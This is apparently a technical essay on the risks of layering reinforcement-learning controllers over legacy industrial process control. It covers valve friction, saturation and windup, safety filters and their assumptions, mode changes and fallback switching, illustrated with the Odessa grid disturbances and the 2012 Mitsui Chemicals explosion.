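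Larger surveys show that poor loops are common, though they measure different things. Desborough and Miller, who worked for the control supplier Honeywell, report on 26,000 PID controllers across the process industries. Only 32 percent performed acceptably or better. Another 32 percent were fair or poor, generally because they were too sluggish or oscillated, and 36 percent were effectively not controlling at all, because they spent much of the time in manual mode or with their output at a limit. (For a few of these, such as a valve used only at start-up, this is normal.)

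The consulting company EnTech audited paper mills in the 1990s, but second-hand reports of its results do not agree well. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* quotes EnTech as finding that half of the loops in a typical mill work well, while Pulp & Paper Canada's *Optimizing Control Loop Performance* (1999) reports that nearly 80 percent of loops make the process more variable. Honeywell and EnTech both sold services to fix bad loops, and the surveys are more than twenty years old. Even so, a company installing a learned controller today should not assume that the loops beneath it work.

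The most common cause of oscillation is valve friction, according to Hägglund in *Industrial Applications of Automatic Performance Monitoring Tools*. A sticking valve does not respond to small changes in its command. The controller's integral term keeps building until the force on the valve overcomes the friction. The valve then jumps, usually far enough to carry the measurement past the setpoint, and the build-up starts again in the other direction. Better tuning does not cure this. The textbook chapter *Loop and Performance Assessment* shows a paper-mill flow loop that oscillates both before and after an engineer substantially retuned it. Measuring the valve's actual position would reveal the fault, but plants rarely do this, as *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment* (2026) notes.

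Such oscillations can go unnoticed for a long time. Hägglund describes a loop that diluted pulp to a target concentration. A sticking water valve made the concentration swing by a few percent, and nobody had noticed. The swing is obvious on a graph, but operators often have only a coarse bar display. When operators do notice an oscillation, many of them weaken the controller, and the textbook chapter adds that most adaptive controllers do the same. The valve still sticks, and the loop now responds poorly to real disturbances too. One line of ABB controllers avoids this by suspending adaptation as soon as it detects an oscillation. A policy that tunes PID loops could make the same mistake, because a sticking valve and an excessive gain can look alike from the measurement alone. The risk is greater if the policy keeps learning online.

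The chapter's test for locating the source is to put the controller in manual mode. If the swing continues, it generally comes from outside the loop. If it stops, the cause is the tuning or the valve, and engineers can check the valve by making a few small steps in the command and seeing whether it follows. They could apply the same test to a learned outer controller by freezing its setpoints. If they had also recorded the loops for some weeks before installing it, they would know which swings were already there.

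Finding the source of an oscillation does not always allow a quick repair. At the Frövi mill in Sweden, monitoring software covers more than 91 percent of the board mill's loops and ranks the ten worst. Staff used the list to find an oscillating loop that controlled the steam pressure difference across a drying cylinder. They put the loop in manual and changed the valve command in repeated steps, but the pressure did not respond. Repairing the actuator would have meant stopping the whole board machine, so they left the loop in manual until the next production stop. Until then, any setpoint that a higher-level controller wrote to the loop would have had no effect.

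## Limits and safety filters that change the controller's commands

A policy's chosen action is the number it outputs, and the executed action is the movement the equipment makes. The two differ most when a loop is left in manual, as at Frövi. More often, the legacy control logic changes a command before passing it on, so the valve moves less far or later than the policy chose. This causes problems when the learned controller keeps calculating as if the plant had carried out the whole command.

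### Clamps, rate limits, deadbands and selectors

A clamp replaces a command outside a permitted range with the nearest end of the range. If $v$ is the chosen command and $u$ the executed one,

$$u=\min(\max(v,u_{\min}),u_{\max})$$

Engineers use clamps to keep equipment within its ratings, or to restrict a controller they do not yet trust. Once a command reaches a limit, increasing it further has no effect, a condition called saturation. The limit may not be visible to the outer controller. If a temperature controller sets the steam flow setpoint to 100 units, but the flow loop's valve delivers only 85 when fully open, the DCS will accept and display the setpoint even though the flow will never reach it.

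A rate limit caps how fast a command can change. Suppose the limit is 1 unit a minute, and the setpoint the controller chooses swings 10 units either side of its average every 20 minutes. Following that swing would require changes of up to 3.1 units a minute, so the executed setpoint rises and falls in straight lines, reaches only 5 units either side of the average and lags by 60 degrees. At a lag of 180 degrees, a correction starts adding to the error. A swing of 2 units with the same period needs at most 0.63 units a minute and passes unchanged, so a commissioning test that uses only small, slow changes will miss the delay.

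A deadband suppresses small changes, usually to reduce valve wear. Its effect depends on what the software compares. Suppose the deadband is 1 percent of valve travel and a policy raises its command by 0.3 percentage points each minute. If the software compares the command with the valve's present position, the valve moves 1.2 points every four minutes. If it compares each command with the previous one, the valve never moves. Policies trained with a smoothness penalty make many small moves, so a deadband affects them more than policies that make larger moves.

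An override selector takes commands from two or more controllers and passes on the highest or the lowest. On the column, a temperature controller might call for 70 percent steam while a pressure controller allows only 55, in which case a low selector passes 55. If a policy replaces the temperature controller, its outputs above 55 have no effect, and the tray temperature depends on the pressure controller's output until the pressure falls.

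### Windup

For example, an outer controller that only integrates might change its steam request by 1 unit a minute for every degree of error, with a clamp limiting the executed request to 100 units. If very cold feed arrives and even full steam leaves the tray 2 °C below target, the controller's internal request keeps rising by 2 units a minute. After 30 minutes it has risen from 100 to 160, while the executed request is still 100.

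The feed then warms up and the tray goes 2 °C above target. The internal request falls by 2 units a minute, so it takes 30 minutes to get from 160 back to 100. The column receives full steam for that half hour although the tray is too hot, and the valve begins to close only afterwards. This problem, called windup, causes a delay equal to the excess request divided by the rate at which the request falls. If the tray were only 1 °C too hot, the valve would stay fully open for an hour.

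Anti-windup logic prevents the excess from building up. A common version feeds the difference between the executed and requested values back into the integrator:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=k\,e+\frac{u-v}{T_t}$$

Here $e$ is the error, $k$ the integral gain and $T_t$ a time constant that sets how quickly the request returns to the limit. With $T_t$ at 1 minute, the request in the example settles only 2 units above the clamp, and the valve starts to close about 42 seconds after the error reverses. A simpler version stops accumulating error whenever the command is at a limit and the error would push it past that limit.

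Both versions need the executed value as an input. In a cascade, the inner controller has to signal that its valve is fully open, or the outer one will keep integrating. Behind a selector, each unselected controller has to track the selected command. These connections are easy to leave out when a vendor adds a new outer layer to an old DCS.

A policy that reads only the present measurements and outputs an absolute valve position cannot wind up, because it carries nothing from one step to the next. Many useful policies do carry information between steps. Designers may add the accumulated error to a policy's inputs to remove lasting error, and that sum grows during saturation just as an integral term does. Other policies output increments, and if the software adds each increment to the last requested value, the request climbs past the clamp. A recurrent network keeps internal values between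 steps and may use its own past commands to estimate the plant's state. After half an hour at the clamp, its estimate could match a column that had received far more than 100 units of steam.

Engineers can freeze the accumulated error during saturation and add each increment to the executed value. A recurrent network has no single number to freeze, so it needs the executed command as an input and training on a simulator that includes the plant's real clamps and selectors. Engineers can test this directly by holding the simulated valve at its limit for half an hour, reversing the error and timing how long the policy's command takes to leave the limit.

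### Plant-level ramp limits in the Odessa disturbances

On 9 May 2021, in an incident that involved no learned controller, a surge arrester failed at a combined-cycle power station near Odessa, Texas, and caused a short circuit on a transformer. Protective relays cleared the fault within three cycles of the 60 Hz supply, and the voltage recovered almost at once, but solar farms up to 200 miles away cut their output by a total of 1,112 MW. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), an investigation by the continental reliability body and its Texas counterpart, found that the farms' own controls and protection caused the losses and that the fault itself had not disconnected any of them.

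One plant lost 153 MW. Its older inverters stop injecting current when the voltage drops below 90 percent of normal, which is called momentary cessation. They should return to their earlier output within about a second of the voltage recovering, and the manufacturer said that nothing in the inverters would have slowed them down much. But as soon as the voltage recovered, the inverters went back to following setpoints from the plant-level controller. That controller had ramp limits, which restrict how fast the plant's output changes so that the grid operator can balance supply and demand. The limits suited ordinary operation, but they made the inverters restore power slowly after a fault, when the grid needed it back quickly.

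The inverters dropped the 153 MW, and the plant-level controller delayed its return. The other 959 MW of lost solar output had separate causes. The largest was a protective function that shut inverters down when they could no longer track the grid's phase (389 MW), followed by overvoltage trips at inverters (269 MW) and on the feeder lines that collect their power (147 MW).

NERC and Texas RE also describe a plant whose inverters stopped during a fault, waited 100 milliseconds after the voltage returned, and then resumed with the last setpoint they had received. That setpoint had been reasonable before the fault, but it called for reactive power, which raises voltage, and the voltage was already high when the inverters resumed. The feeder protection tripped and the plant's output fell to zero. The investigators believe poor coordination between the inverter and plant-level controls was the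 cause.

The other mismatch appeared about six minutes later, when the grid frequency briefly reached 60.028 Hz. Plants in Texas do not respond to a rise in frequency until it passes 60.017 Hz, and should then reduce power in proportion to the excess. The excess of 0.011 Hz called for a cut of 0.37 percent, or 0.37 MW at a 100 MW plant, but several plants cut their output far more. At one of them, the frequency response appeared to interact with the ramping controls.

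The investigators concluded that simulation studies before connection should have revealed the ramp-limit problem. Several owners told them that their plants had "operated as designed", which may have been true of each layer separately. A similar loss occurred in another disturbance near Odessa in 2022. ERCOT (2022), which operates most of the Texas grid, attributed 147 MW of the about 1,710 MW of lost solar output to a slow ramp after low voltage at one site. It is unclear from that description whether a plant-level controller was again responsible.

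A learned plant-level controller could have the same problem for two reasons. An old ramp limit beneath it could slow the plant's response to a correct recovery command. The policy itself could also recover too slowly, because a reward that penalises rapid changes during ordinary operation trains it to ramp slowly after a fault too, unless the training includes faults. Both possibilities are inferred from the 2021 findings, but engineers can check for them in simulation by dropping the voltage and timing the recovery with every control layer connected.

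### How safety filters choose a replacement action

A safety filter is software that checks proposed actions and replaces any that would break a stated limit. A clamp is a simple example. More elaborate filters decide what to permit using the plant's current state and usually a model of how the plant will respond.

The most widely used design replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, an operation called projection. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as

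$$u^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{\tilde u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,\tilde u)\le 0$$

where $u$ is the chosen action, $x$ the state of the plant, and $s(x,\tilde u)\le 0$ the rule that a permitted action must satisfy. Suppose two reboilers share a steam main that can supply 120 units. A policy chooses 80 for one and 60 for the other, which is 20 too many. The nearest permitted pair is 70 and 50. Separate clamps at 60 would also protect the main, but they would forbid a harmless choice such as 90 and 20.

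A control barrier function supplies a rule for limits on the plant's state, such as a minimum level. It is a quantity $h(x)$ that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use the condition

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The plant may approach the edge, but each step may use up only a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance.

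Take the liquid level $L$ in the base of the column, with a minimum of 20 percent, so that $h=L-20$. In a simple model, liquid flowing down adds 6 points each step, and a steam valve open by $u$ percent boils off $0.1u$ points:

$$L_{t+1}=L_t+6-0.1u$$

Let $\eta$ be 0.2. At a level of 30, $h$ is 10, so its next value must be at least 8, and the filter permits up to 80 percent steam. If the policy chooses 90 percent, the filter reduces it to 80. The limit is 64 percent at a level of 22 and 60 percent at a level of 20, which holds the level steady. The filter restricts the policy little when the level is high and gradually more as the level drops.

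A predictive filter permits an action only if the model shows, several steps ahead, that a safe sequence of later moves would still be available. This matters when the equipment is slow. Suppose the steam valve can close by only 5 points a step, the level is 24 and the valve is at 80. If the valve starts closing now, the level falls no lower than 21. If the policy keeps the valve at 80 for one more step, the level is still 22 after that step, but it then falls to 19 before the valve can close far enough. A predictive filter therefore starts closing the valve when the level is 24.

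A Lyapunov-based acceptance test checks stability using a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero at the desired operating point and positive everywhere else. If $V$ keeps falling, the plant is returning to that point. For a tray with a target of 80 °C, a simple choice is $V=(T-80)^2$, which is 16 at 84 °C. From there, the test accepts an action that the model predicts will bring the tray to 83.5 °C, because $V$ would fall to 12.25, and rejects one predicted to bring it to 84.5 °C, because $V$ would rise to 20.25.

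*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a framework of this kind built by Cui and colleagues. A supervisory layer accepts the policy's action only if it meets stability and safety conditions. Otherwise, a predictive controller or a stabilising fallback controller takes over for that action. Unlike projection, this method discards the rejected action entirely. It can also reject a profitable move to a different operating point, because any movement away from the old point raises $V$.

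### What filtering does to learning

In the example of the two reboilers, the filter also turns choices of 90 and 70 or 75 and 55 into 70 and 50. All three choices produce the same steam flows, next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. An ordinary clamp does the same to a single command. In the windup example, every request from 100 to 160 had the same effect.

Aliasing can remove the signal a policy learns from. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. For a policy that outputs one definite action per state, the update is

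$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\pi(x)\,\nabla_u q(x,u)\right]$$

where $q$ is the critic's estimate. If 75 and 55 earns exactly as much as 90 and 70, an accurate critic is flat between them, and its slope $\nabla_u q$ in that direction is zero. The update cannot tell the policy that it is asking for too much steam. It can still improve the split between the reboilers, since 81 and 59 produces 71 and 49, a different result. When a policy has only one command, no other direction remains.

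Kushwaha and Biron found that a safety filter could prevent learning on CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole with a single command. With the filter active during training, 4 of 10 runs never learned and scored between 8 and 32, while the others scored about 136. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55 percent of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole action range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

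The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as

$$w\,\lVert u-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

In the reboiler example, the penalty is now 800$w$ for correcting 90 and 70 and 50$w$ for correcting 75 and 55, so moving towards the permitted region again reduces the policy's penalty. (Kushwaha and Biron first divide each correction by half the width of the command's range.) With $w=0.3$, all four stalled runs recovered, scoring 134 to 137 without violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With $w=1$, one run recovered only partly.

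The penalty also discourages reliance on the filter. Without it, a policy that always chooses 90 and 70 receives the same reward as one that chooses 70 and 50, and operators see no difference between the two on their screens. If someone later bypasses the filter, the main has to supply 160 units instead of 120. Logging both the chosen and the executed actions would reveal the difference before that happens, and a growing gap is a useful warning sign.

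During training, designers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the value of the actions the policy chooses, or build it into the policy and send the learning signal back through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable result is the same either way. In practice, they found aliasing more harmful with the filter inside the policy, because the projection's slope is always zero in the direction across the boundary. With the filter in the environment, an imperfect critic may smooth over the flat region. This smoothing is not reliable, since the stalled CartPole runs also had the filter in the environment.

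Some designs mix the two arrangements by training the critic on executed actions but using it to evaluate chosen ones. Whenever the filter intervenes, the policy relies on the critic's estimates for actions the critic has never trained on. When Kushwaha and Biron tried this, 1 of 10 CartPole runs stalled even with the correction penalty, and training was about six times slower.

### Training with and without the filter

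Engineers can add the filter after training a policy or keep it active throughout training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with the filter active can in principle still reach the best safe performance, provided that the filter is permissive enough. The proof concerns the best policy that exists, and training may still fail to find it, as the stalled runs show.

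A safety filter has to block unsafe commands without restricting the controller more than necessary, which is difficult in practice. A filter that permits almost nothing is safe but nearly useless. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained both a filter and a policy. Removing a term that discouraged unnecessary restriction left the filter working but weakened control performance.

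Training with the filter has a clear advantage when the trials take place on real equipment. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports experiments on a small quadrotor drone flying a figure of eight, with five trials per method. Standard training broke constraints 47.7 percent of the time during training, and the resulting policy scored 263.5. Training with a predictive filter and a moderate correction penalty reduced violations to 6.3 percent and raised the score to 316.1. A penalty ten times larger cut violations to 2.7 percent and made the commands smoother, but the score dropped to 305.5. Standard training with one setting changed had 14.3 percent violations and scored 311.7, so much of the filter's gain in score depends on the choice of baseline. The filter's advantage in violations is larger, although the results varied a lot between trials.

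Kushwaha and Biron compared training with a safety filter to training that only penalised violations, on six simulated cart and drone tasks. With their main filtered method, no test episode broke a limit the filter protected. Policies trained with penalties alone broke those limits in 1.2 to 9.6 percent of CartPole episodes and at most 1 percent of drone episodes. On one drone task, filtered training also led to fewer violations during training, with 5.7 per thousand steps compared with 13.8 and 24.5 for two penalty-based methods.

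The filter enforced only the limits its designers had written into it. On the two three-dimensional drone tasks, the filtered policies broke other limits, on speed and angle, in 6.3 and 12.6 percent of steps. The penalty-based policies broke none, because their penalty covered every limit. For a plant, this suggests using the filter for the most important limits and penalizing violations of every limit in the reward.

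Adding a filter after training also worked fairly well. Kushwaha and Biron ran a statistical safety test on 120 policies trained without the filter, and adding it raised the number that passed from 78 to 114. On the drone tasks, policies trained with both the filter and the correction penalty hardly needed the filter by the end of training. With it switched off, at most 2.1 percent of episodes on any task were unsafe on average.

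Unlike the drones, simulated walking and running robots stayed close to their speed limit, because going faster earned more reward. The policies were near the limit for 69 percent of steps on one robot and 99 percent on the other, so small model errors mattered most of the time. Many industrial processes resemble the robots more than the drones, because the most profitable operating point often lies at a limit on temperature, purity or throughput.

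Correction penalties work less well when safe actions and good actions differ. Markgraf and colleagues tested them on four simulated tasks. The penalties helped a great deal with balancing a pendulum and a drone, where safe actions and good actions are mostly the same, though too large a penalty made pendulum performance much worse with one algorithm. They helped slightly with managing a building's heating and electricity costs. In a navigation task whose shortest path runs close to obstacles, they made one algorithm perform slightly worse. For one algorithm, building the filter into the policy and correcting the learning rule to suit always matched or beat treating the filter as part of the environment and adding a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

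### What the guarantees assume

A guarantee that a filter will keep a plant safe is always conditional. The conditions differ between designs.

| Check | What has to be true of the model | What has to be true of sensors and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp or rate limit | Uses no model, but its numbers must suit the present situation | The equipment follows the limited command |
| Projection onto a permitted set | Every action in the set is safe in the present state | The measured state is correct |
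| Control barrier function | The one-step prediction error is smaller than the allowed margin | The measured state is correct, and the equipment can make the required correction |
| Predictive filter | Errors stay within bounds over the whole forecast, and the plant is safe at the end of it | The starting state is correct, and the equipment can carry out the later moves |
| Lyapunov acceptance test | When the model predicts a fall in $V$, the real $V$ falls too | Every quantity in $V$ is measured or well estimated |

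In the column example, a barrier filter can fail to enforce its own limit if its model is wrong. Suppose the steam pressure rises, so that each percent of valve opening boils off 0.12 points of level instead of the 0.1 in the model. At a level of 22, the filter still permits a valve opening of 64 percent, and the level drops to 20.3. At the next step it permits 61 percent, and the level drops to 19.0, below the minimum. A margin of 1.3 points in the barrier condition would have covered the error, but it would also have reduced the permitted opening at a level of 22 from 64 percent to 51, even when the model was right.

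A sensor fault can defeat the filter even if its model is perfect. If the level transmitter reads 2 points high, a true level of 20 appears as 22. The filter then permits 64 percent steam, and the true level falls below the minimum while the calculated level looks safe. Eventually the filter may hold the displayed level at 20 while the true level is 18. As at the Florida station, extra copies of the same signal would not help, but an independent level measurement might.

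Engineers often set the margin from recorded prediction errors. Kushwaha and Biron set theirs to cover 95 percent of the errors recorded under one policy. Under other policies, the same margin covered as little as 3 percent of the errors on some drone tasks. Gathering data with larger deliberate variations in the commands raised typical coverage on the drones to between 88 and 96 percent. A margin that worked during commissioning may therefore be too small after the vendor updates the policy, even if the plant has not changed.

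A more accurate model does not always make a safety filter work. Kushwaha and Biron made a simulated drone 5 percent heavier, and it then broke the minimum-altitude limit in every episode of the three-dimensional tasks, even with the filter on. The result was the same when they replaced the filter's learned model with a physical one whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller but which still described the original drone. The drone's thrust could vary by only 10 percent either side of the amount needed to hover, so the added weight used up half of the spare thrust. A one-step delay also caused violations in 93 and 100 percent of episodes on the two CartPole tasks. Worn pumps, fouled heat exchangers and slow valves similarly reduce an old plant's ability to correct errors, and a filter cannot command more correction than the equipment can deliver.

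Freezing the policy and filter and testing them together avoids assumptions about the model. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of episodes are unsafe, Kushwaha and Biron allow at most 8 unsafe episodes in 300. The result applies only to that policy, that filter and the tested conditions, and it no longer applies after any retraining. A 5 percent risk per episode would also be far too high for a chemical plant. Showing a risk below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes with no unsafe ones, which in practice requires a simulator.

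## Mode changes, handover and fallback control

A safety filter corrects individual commands and leaves the policy in control. Sometimes the policy has to hand over control because an operator distrusts it, its data link fails, or the plant enters a state that the policy's training did not cover. The equipment's mode then determines what takes over, and several other functions may change at the same time.

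### Modes and mode confusion

The steam flow loop on the distillation column can run in any of the usual modes. The names of these modes vary between suppliers, and some suppliers call the mode "cascade" whenever another controller supplies the setpoint.

| Mode of the steam flow loop | Source of the flow setpoint | What positions the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | None in use | The opening an operator types in |
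| Automatic | The operator | The flow controller |
| Cascade | The tray temperature controller in the DCS | The flow controller |
| Remote setpoint | A policy or other software outside the DCS | The flow controller |

Suppose a technician switches the steam flow loop from cascade to manual to work on a sticking valve. The loop stops correcting for pressure changes in the steam main. The temperature controller keeps calculating flow setpoints that no longer reach the valve, so it may wind up. A policy that writes the temperature setpoint also loses its effect on the column, even though the temperature controller's display still reads "automatic".

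Mode confusion is a mismatch between the actual mode and the one that an operator believes is active or a controller's software assumes is active. (A mode can affect a much larger system too, as with the Spanish generators whose fixed power factor mode kept them from adjusting to grid voltage before the 2025 blackout.)

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that calculates chilled-water valve positions for 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel. So far it has run only in shadow mode, in which the software logs its commands without sending them. Tests caught a software fault that gave 78 of the units an active status when their commands were empty. Anyone relying on that status would have thought the controller was moving 78 valves.

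The live data also showed that the fan in one type of unit was off in 23 percent of the five-minute control cycles, whereas the historical data had shown it as always on. Opening the valve cools a room very little when the fan is off, so a policy cannot account for the failed command unless the fan status is one of its inputs.

A policy therefore needs the mode among its inputs, and its designers have to decide what it may command in each mode. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at two sites where DeepMind, Google and the equipment supplier Trane tested a learned controller. Some cooling plants can cool water either by running refrigeration machines, called chillers, or by using cold outdoor conditions with the compressors off. The permitted actions and limits differ between the two modes. The learned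 controller always produced commands for both, and the building ignored those that did not apply. This is simple, but the logs then contain commands that had no effect.

### The Mitsui Chemicals explosion of 22 April 2012

On 22 April 2012, a reactor exploded at Mitsui Chemicals' Iwakuni-Ohtake Works in western Japan, killing one person and injuring 25. The incident did not involve a learned controller. Mitsui Chemicals' *Resorcinol Plant Accident Investigation Committee Report* (2013), by outside specialists the company appointed, traces the explosion to an operator releasing an interlock.

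The reactor made an organic peroxide by blowing air through a hot liquid for about 40 hours. The peroxide slowly decomposes and gives off heat, and it decomposes faster as it gets hotter. The cooling coils were only in the lower part of the vessel. There was no mechanical stirrer, so rising gas bubbles had to circulate the liquid past the coils.

Late on 21 April the site lost its steam supply, and at 23:32 staff began an emergency shutdown of the resorcinol plant, which was 36 hours into a batch. The interlock worked correctly. It replaced the air with nitrogen, which stopped the reaction and kept the liquid moving, and it switched the coils to emergency cooling water.

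The temperature near the coils peaked at 97.7 °C and began to fall at 23:56, after the operator had asked for more water pressure. By 0:40 it was 96.1 °C. The operator thought the temperature was falling too slowly and knew from ordinary batches that the normal circulating water cooled well. To switch back to it, he released the interlock, which also stopped the nitrogen.

| Function | Normal reaction | Interlock active | Interlock released |
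|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water | Circulating | Emergency | Circulating |
| Air | On | Off | Off |
| Nitrogen | Off | On | Off |
| Stirring | By air | By nitrogen | None |

The release restored the normal cooling water but not the air that normally stirred the liquid. The temperature near the coils kept falling, which seemed to confirm the operator's decision, but above the coils it began to rise within minutes. The committee's flow simulation showed the upper liquid almost completely still 15 minutes after the nitrogen stopped.

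At 1:33 the upper thermometers reached 104 °C and set off an alarm. The operator thought they were measuring the gas above the liquid and added water from the top. At 1:45 he realised that the nitrogen was off and then prepared to restart the air compressor. It started at 2:11, but the pressure was already rising fast. The reactor, designed for 0.8 megapascals, burst at an estimated 8 megapascals or more. The explosion damaged 999 buildings and homes outside the site.

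According to the committee, the operator knew that releasing the interlock would stop the nitrogen, but he did not notice that it had stopped. The main DCS screen did not show nitrogen flow, and no alarm signalled the loss of stirring gas. Temperatures appeared as numbers, which made trends hard to see. The manual gave no conditions for a safe release, and the operator did not follow the prescribed release procedure.

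Mitsui's corrective plan separated the functions that releasing the interlock had changed together. Nitrogen would keep flowing after a release, and an alarm would sound if the stirring gas stopped. Staff could release the interlock only at 80 °C or below, with no more than 1 percent oxygen and the chief's confirmation. At the cooling rate on the night of the accident, reaching 80 °C would have taken over seven more hours, so the company also planned to extend the cooling coils up to the liquid surface.

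Japan's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health also investigated the explosion. Its *Chemical plant explosion caused by runaway reaction after stirring was suspended* also recommends that cancelling a shutdown should never automatically stop the nitrogen. It adds that the emergency nitrogen flow was less than half the normal flow of stirring air, so mixing was already weaker before the shutdown was cancelled.

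A policy that could choose the cooling mode might make the same mistake. If its reward depended only on the temperature near the coils, the release would have increased that reward. Releasing an interlock could also return a loop to remote setpoint mode and put a policy back in control of a plant that is still recovering. Engineers can avoid this by requiring a separate action to switch the policy back on.

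A more recent accident shows how a mode change can remove a safeguard without anyone replacing it. In April 2024, an electric heater ruptured at a gas plant in Western Australia and caused a flash fire. According to *Regeneration gas heater rupture* (2025), a bulletin from the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, a compressor failure had led to a change in operation. The unit was in manual mode and an operator had misaligned a valve, so no gas flowed to carry heat away. A faulty temperature sensor downstream kept the over-temperature interlock from working. The vessel's own temperature was displayed only on a meter beside it, not in the control room.

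WorkSafe WA found that the plant had no checklist for changing the operating mode and did not adequately control work in manual mode. It recommends formally reviewing mode changes and using interim safeguards that keep the alternative mode equally safe. The bulletin does not mention a learned controller or describe anyone mistaking the operating mode, but the same review would suit a plant that falls back to manual whenever its learned policy fails.

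### Bumpless transfer

Suppose a learned controller is holding the steam valve at 62 percent when an operator switches the controller off. The PID controller has been idle, and its stored output is 40 percent. If it resumes from that value, the valve immediately closes by 22 percentage points even though nothing in the column has changed.

For a bumpless transfer, the idle controller's output has to equal the executed command $u$. Leaving out the derivative term, the DCS continually sets the PID controller's integral contribution to

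$$I=u-K_pe$$

With a gain $K_p$ of 3 and an error $e$ of 1 °C, $I$ is 59. At handover, the proportional term adds 3 and the first command is 62.

The two controllers may still have different targets. If the policy has been running the tray at 77 °C and the PID setpoint is 80 °C, the valve starts at 62 percent but then begins to open. With an integral time of 10 steps, the integral term adds 0.9 points on the first step. Engineers can avoid this by setting the PID setpoint to the current temperature at handover and moving it back gradually. But if the policy has driven the tray to a bad temperature, the PID controller will hold it there until the setpoint moves.

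Returning control to a policy needs a different method, because many policies have no integral term to adjust. Ali and colleagues limit each command to within 10 percentage points of the last executed one, whichever controller issued it. If the valve is at 62 percent and the policy's output is 40, the next three commands are 52, 42 and 40. A limit based on the policy's own last output would permit a jump from 62 straight to 40. Handover is also harder for a policy with memory, because its input still includes moves made by another controller. Ali and colleagues' policy uses the last 20 five-minute steps, so this lasts for 100 minutes after a handover.

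Smooth transfer can be dangerous in an emergency. If a valve is limited to moving 10 percentage points every five minutes, closing it from 62 percent takes seven moves and 30 minutes. A fallback controller that has to stop a tank from overfilling needs a higher limit, and a trip should bypass the limit entirely.

### Watchdogs and stale data

A watchdog is a timer that starts the fallback controller if the policy's computer stops responding. The computer usually increases a counter after every calculation, and the DCS restarts the timer each time the counter changes. If the timer runs out, the DCS switches to the fallback controller.

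A counter may keep running after the policy has stopped receiving new measurements. Engineers can prevent this by incrementing it only after the policy completes a calculation with fresh data. They also need to set a maximum age for measurements. If an error of up to $\varepsilon$ is acceptable and the quantity changes at a rate of at most $r$, the maximum age is $\varepsilon/r$. For example, if a level can change by up to 2 percentage points a minute and an error of 1 point is acceptable, the maximum age is 30 seconds.

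In the DeepMind and Trane trials, the software filled short gaps in the data with earlier readings, looking back over a configurable period. This suits a large building, where temperatures change slowly. But in a tank whose level rises by 2 points a minute, a five-minute-old reading could be wrong by 10 points.

When a network link fails, many devices keep using the last setpoint they received. If a policy has lowered a setpoint for the night and the link fails before morning, the equipment may hold the night setting all day while appearing to work normally. The fallback therefore needs its own setpoint or schedule, and the operator's screen should show when the last remote command arrived.

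### Switching while the fallback can still recover

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s, combines a complex controller, a simpler and better understood one, and logic that decides which is in control. In a plant, the complex controller would be the learned policy and the simpler one the fallback. The logic lets the policy act only while the plant is in a recoverable state, meaning a state from which the fallback could still keep it within its safe limits. Switching to the fallback only when the plant reaches a limit is usually too late to stop it from crossing that limit.

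Take a tank whose level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, with a trip at 90 percent. The fallback needs 3 minutes to take over and stop the rise. If the level keeps rising at the full rate until then, the switch must come by

$$90-2\times3=84\ \text{percent}$$

If the switch comes at 85 percent instead, the level reaches the trip before the fallback can stop it.

A practical rule also has to allow for measurement error and the time between checks. Let $T$ be the takeover time, $\Delta$ the interval between checks, $\varepsilon$ the largest measurement error and $r_{\max}$ the fastest rise the policy could cause. The policy may stay in control while the measured level $L$ satisfies

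$$L+r_{\max}(T+\Delta)+\varepsilon\le90$$

With one check a minute, an error of 1 point and a maximum rise of 2 points a minute, the limit is 81 percent. If the policy can open the inlet far enough to raise the level by 4 points a minute, the limit falls to 73 percent, even if the level is currently steady.

A watchdog alone would not protect this tank. If the policy's computer failed with the level at 83 percent and the watchdog had a two-minute timeout, the level would be 87 percent when the fallback started and would peak at 93 percent. A level check in the DCS would switch to the fallback half a minute after the computer failed, because it responds to the level itself, whatever the cause of the rise.

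These calculations assume that the fallback works from the states the policy reaches. A PID controller tuned for ordinary operation may be unstable near the more profitable operating point a policy has found. It may also depend on the same faulty level transmitter as the policy. Engineers can test the assumption by saving states from the policy's simulated runs and starting the fallback from each one, including states with a full tank, a saturated valve or a missing measurement.

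*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement for a power grid. The system predicts how a policy's action would affect power lines, then simulates how it would affect grid frequency. If the action would overload a line or push the frequency low enough to disconnect customers, the system uses a conventional PID action instead. The proposal describes this as keeping worst-case performance no worse than current industry standards. That holds only if the policy's earlier actions have left the grid in a state the PID controller can handle. The published algorithm does not run the same two checks on the PID action.

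### Repeated switching

The grid algorithm also makes a new choice at every step, so control could pass back and forth many times. In the tank example, suppose the logic switches to the fallback at 84 percent and returns control to the policy as soon as the level drops below 84. If the policy keeps raising the level, it will soon trigger another switch, and the valve may jump at each one.

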